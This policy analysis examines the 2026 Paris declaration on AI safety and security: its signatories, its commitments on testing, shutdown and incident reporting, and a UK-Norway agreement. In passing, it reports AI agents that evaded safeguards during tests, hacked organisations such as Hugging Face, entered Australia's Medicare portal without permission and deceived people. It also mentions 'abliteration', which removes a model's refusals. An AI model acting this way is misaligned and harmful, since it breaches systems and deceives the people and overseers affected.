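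The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

Japan's government contradicts the Dutch list. According to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Japan decided not to join, and its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that it should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. This error makes the British entry doubtful too. Burnham took part in the meeting, but Stanciuc (2026) counted only six endorsing countries on the evening of 10 November in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Britain and Sierra Leone may have joined later, since the declaration was open to new endorsements.

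France is the only country on the Canadian list that had not signed the September appeal. Fifteen of the appeal's twenty signatories are missing from the list, including Germany, Singapore, Kenya and Australia. Short notice may explain some of these absences.

The new element was the companies, of which Canada lists ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important names, because their agents had caused several of the summer's incidents. Hugging Face had been the victim of one.

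Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are absent. Meta's absence is unsurprising because it had also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Google had signed the whole Code, which already requires outside testing in most cases, so opposition to independent evaluators is unlikely to be why it stayed away from Paris.

Four research and civil-society organisations signed as well: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, and Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute.

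Neither the US nor Japan signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part. Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone".

### What the signatories promised

The declaration has three main commitments. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They accept that everyone who builds, sells or regulates AI is responsible for their own part in it. They will also share information about incidents and set up early warnings.

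The risks they name include cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They want the Network to help make test results comparable between countries. The table shows the main promises and how the text limits each one.

| Promise | Who makes it | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Support evaluation by qualified independent testers | Developers | Only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements |
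| Build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Only for operations within their control |
| Disclose what models can do, their limitations and known risks | Developers | No set form or date |
| Comply strictly with safety standards | All signatories | Only standards that a national authority has set or recognised |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | Only non-sensitive findings; no host or opening date |
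| Share timely information on serious incidents | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements; no time limit |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
| Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments | They recognise the need; no promise of a law |

Signatories face no deadlines or penalties, and no organisation checks whether they keep their word. The promise to comply with safety standards adds little, because developers in the EU must already obey the AI Act, and the promise has no effect in countries whose authorities have not set or recognised a standard for frontier models.

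The demand for outside testing weakened between September and November. The Call asked for mandatory tests before release. In Paris, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The Paris text covers a model's whole life in general terms but does not mention testing before release. The phrase about existing arrangements would let OpenAI and Anthropic continue as they were, because both already gave some models to outside testers. The softer wording may have been necessary to get their signatures.

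The Paris text is more demanding than the Call on shutdown. The Call said only that AI must remain under human control, while in Paris the developers promised ways to stop a model during training and internal use. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers models that are still being tested, which is when the summer's best-known incidents happened. The Paris promise does cover that stage, though it is voluntary and therefore weaker than a law.

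The published versions also differ in wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text omits it. The three commitments don't explain how anyone would verify a developer's claims, so the extra word changes little in practice.

### What a standard format for test results could add

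The promise to publish findings in a standard form is the closest to researchers' own work. The Network's first joint exercise had shown why a standard form was needed, when three institutes got different scores for the same model because they had used different settings. If every report listed the model version, prompts, limits on the model's answers and grading method, readers could tell whether two scores were comparable.

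The repository could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. A ministry without an institute could then look up a model's test results before buying it, and researchers in Nairobi could rerun a test in Kiswahili without designing one from scratch.

The value of the repository will depend on what the signatories consider sensitive. Instructions for building a weapon should stay private. But a company could also call a finding sensitive because it would embarrass the company or help a competitor, and there is nothing in the text about who decides. If the repository left out the names of the models, as the Network has often done in its joint tests, evaluators could still use it to improve their methods, but customers would not learn which product to avoid.

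### The agreement between Britain and Norway

Three days after the Paris meeting, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). They agreed to explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and its partner, AI Norway. The two organisations would share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, as well as what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The countries' national cyber agencies would also take part in the cooperation on cybersecurity.

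The statement covers much else, including computing infrastructure, military uses of AI and quantum technology. It creates no legal rights or obligations, and all the cooperation depends on available resources. The ministers promised to stay in contact but set no date for a first joint test.

Even so, it may do more for safety research than its status suggests. Norway helped lead a call for trusted evaluators in every region and now has a way to learn from the best-known foreign institute. Britain, which was missing from that call, gets a partner for the international standards work it wants to do. The text does not mention sharing unreleased models, so Norwegian testers are not promised access to the next model that OpenAI or Anthropic gives to UK AISI.

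### Did the incidents or the researchers prompt these moves?

The incidents explain the timing better. AI safety institutes had been testing models since late 2023, and researchers had been warning about loss of control for longer, but neither had led to a joint demand like the one in September. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, The Straits Times reports. Within about two months, twenty countries had signed the Call.

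The signatories' first reason is that AI systems evaded safeguards during tests and got into real systems without permission. Their second is that "leading scientists and executives" have issued warnings. They do not cite a study or name an institute.

Many of the warnings that month also came from inside the leading labs. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which is independent of the companies, warned on 21 September, the day the Call appeared, that safeguards were "unravelling". Leaders must have agreed on the Call's text by then, though some may have heard the panel's views earlier.

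The incidents and the research overlapped as causes. UK AISI's report of 4 August, on agents that had deceived real people during its own tests, was both research and an account of an incident. Outside testers had therefore supplied some of the evidence that alarmed governments, though only after one of their experiments had gone wrong.

Researchers' influence is easier to see in the remedies. Testing before release, enough access for evaluators and thresholds based on capability all appeared in earlier work by institutes and nonprofits, and several were already in the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Leaders who wanted to respond in September could use these ideas. The Paris signatories name the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process among the foundations of their text.

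The Paris text also contains specialist language. One passage concerns "abliteration", which means altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. Someone with technical knowledge must have advised the drafters, but that person could have worked for a company. Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for frontier developers on 14 September, Anthropic had announced a partnership on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI had published its own safety proposals on 21 September. All three companies signed in Paris.

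The signatures of LawZero and the other three organisations show that some researchers approved of the result, but not who wrote it. Bengio is the expert with the clearest record of involvement. He helped write the safety chapter of the EU Code and leads the International AI Safety Report, but we cannot tell from his signature alone which sentences he changed, if any.

Japan valued its experts but still declined a joint demand. Takaichi told the meeting that Japan would draw on its AI safety institute to work with other countries on risk assessment and information sharing. She also said that there were various possible approaches to oversight and that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

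### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia is a more direct test because it has a safety institute and has had its own incident, in which an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about it months later, and Parliament held hearings.

That sequence did not need a safety institute. The government had to wait for OpenAI to share the information it had, and Australia's AI Safety Institute had no power to make the company report sooner. An institute that tests models in a laboratory is also badly placed to notice an agent in a health portal, since that is the job of the portal's network defenders.

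The institute did have relevant skills, since Australian testers had helped run the hacking benchmarks in the Network's third joint exercise. That experience could help members of parliament ask OpenAI better questions, for example about what the agent was trying to achieve, whether the company's monitoring had missed the breach, and which safeguards were switched off. We could credit the institute with a part in the political response only if we found its analysis in the evidence to Parliament or in the government's reasons for acting. Without that, the case supports the view that governments act in response to incidents and experts help afterwards.

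Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the September Call, which asks for shared reporting of serious incidents. The breach could well explain why he signed, if ministers knew about it by then. But nineteen other countries signed the same text, so Australia might have joined anyway.

Australia is on neither published list for the Paris declaration, although the declaration covers late reporting and liability for cross-border harm, two of the problems the breach exposed. Its absence suggests that direct experience of an incident is not enough to bring a government into every joint effort. The late invitations may explain the absence, and a later Australian endorsement would support that explanation.

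### Signatures without enforcement

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, says the Paris declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Each developer can still decide for itself how dangerous a model may be before work on it stops. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China.

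The Seoul commitments strengthen this criticism. They set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, which the Paris declaration does not. The deadline apparently hurried some companies, but eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by the end of 2025. Leicht's argument also implies that American developers will ignore declarations when compliance is expensive and the US government does not insist on it.

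Supporters can reply that an agreement may be useful before it is enforceable. Chatham House describes the September text as "just a call to action" but sees it as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. If another serious incident persuaded governments to legislate, they could do so faster because they would already have a list of duties, some trained evaluators and common terms, including a definition of an incident.

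Macron went further in an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), saying that France and its partners were starting to create frontier AI regulation. He wanted a European law and hoped to persuade the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. He was speaking largely about protecting children, the subject of a separate charter that OpenAI and Anthropic were also due to join.

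Safety frameworks partly support the reply, since they moved from a voluntary promise at Seoul into the EU Code. But the EU was already writing that Code to implement a law it had passed, and most of the countries that signed in September have no such law to implement. The common terms are also less ready than supporters suggest. The Paris signatories agreed that a shared classification of incidents would be valuable, but they have not yet written one.

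### Later events that could decide between the two readings

The next serious incident abroad will be the most informative test of the declaration. If a developer that signed in Paris told the affected government within days, that would be a clear improvement on what happened in Australia. But the declaration may not be the reason, because in October a new American task force also told developers that they must report security incidents. If a developer promptly reported an incident to Australia or Norway without the US requiring it, that would be better evidence of the declaration's effect than a report to the US.

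The repository is another test of the declaration, and an easier one to follow. If OpenAI and Anthropic published results in the same format, including some that made their models look bad, that would count in the declaration's favour. A website that was still empty after a year, or held only results already in the companies' system cards, would suggest that the sceptics were right.

British legislation could show whether the common terms are useful. According to Chatham House, Narayan announced in the autumn that the government would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. If Britain, Canada and Norway adopted the same definition of an incident, a company could send one report to all three, and researchers could compare the figures. If their definitions were incompatible, the governments would not be using the common text they signed.

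The British presidency of the G20 will test whether a group that includes the United States and China can turn expert advice into joint demands. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise in Paris and intends to make AI a priority in 2027. Another declaration with the same qualifiers would add little, even with more signatures. An agreement that let foreign evaluators test American and Chinese models before release would be a real change, especially if a developer then had to delay a model because of their findings.
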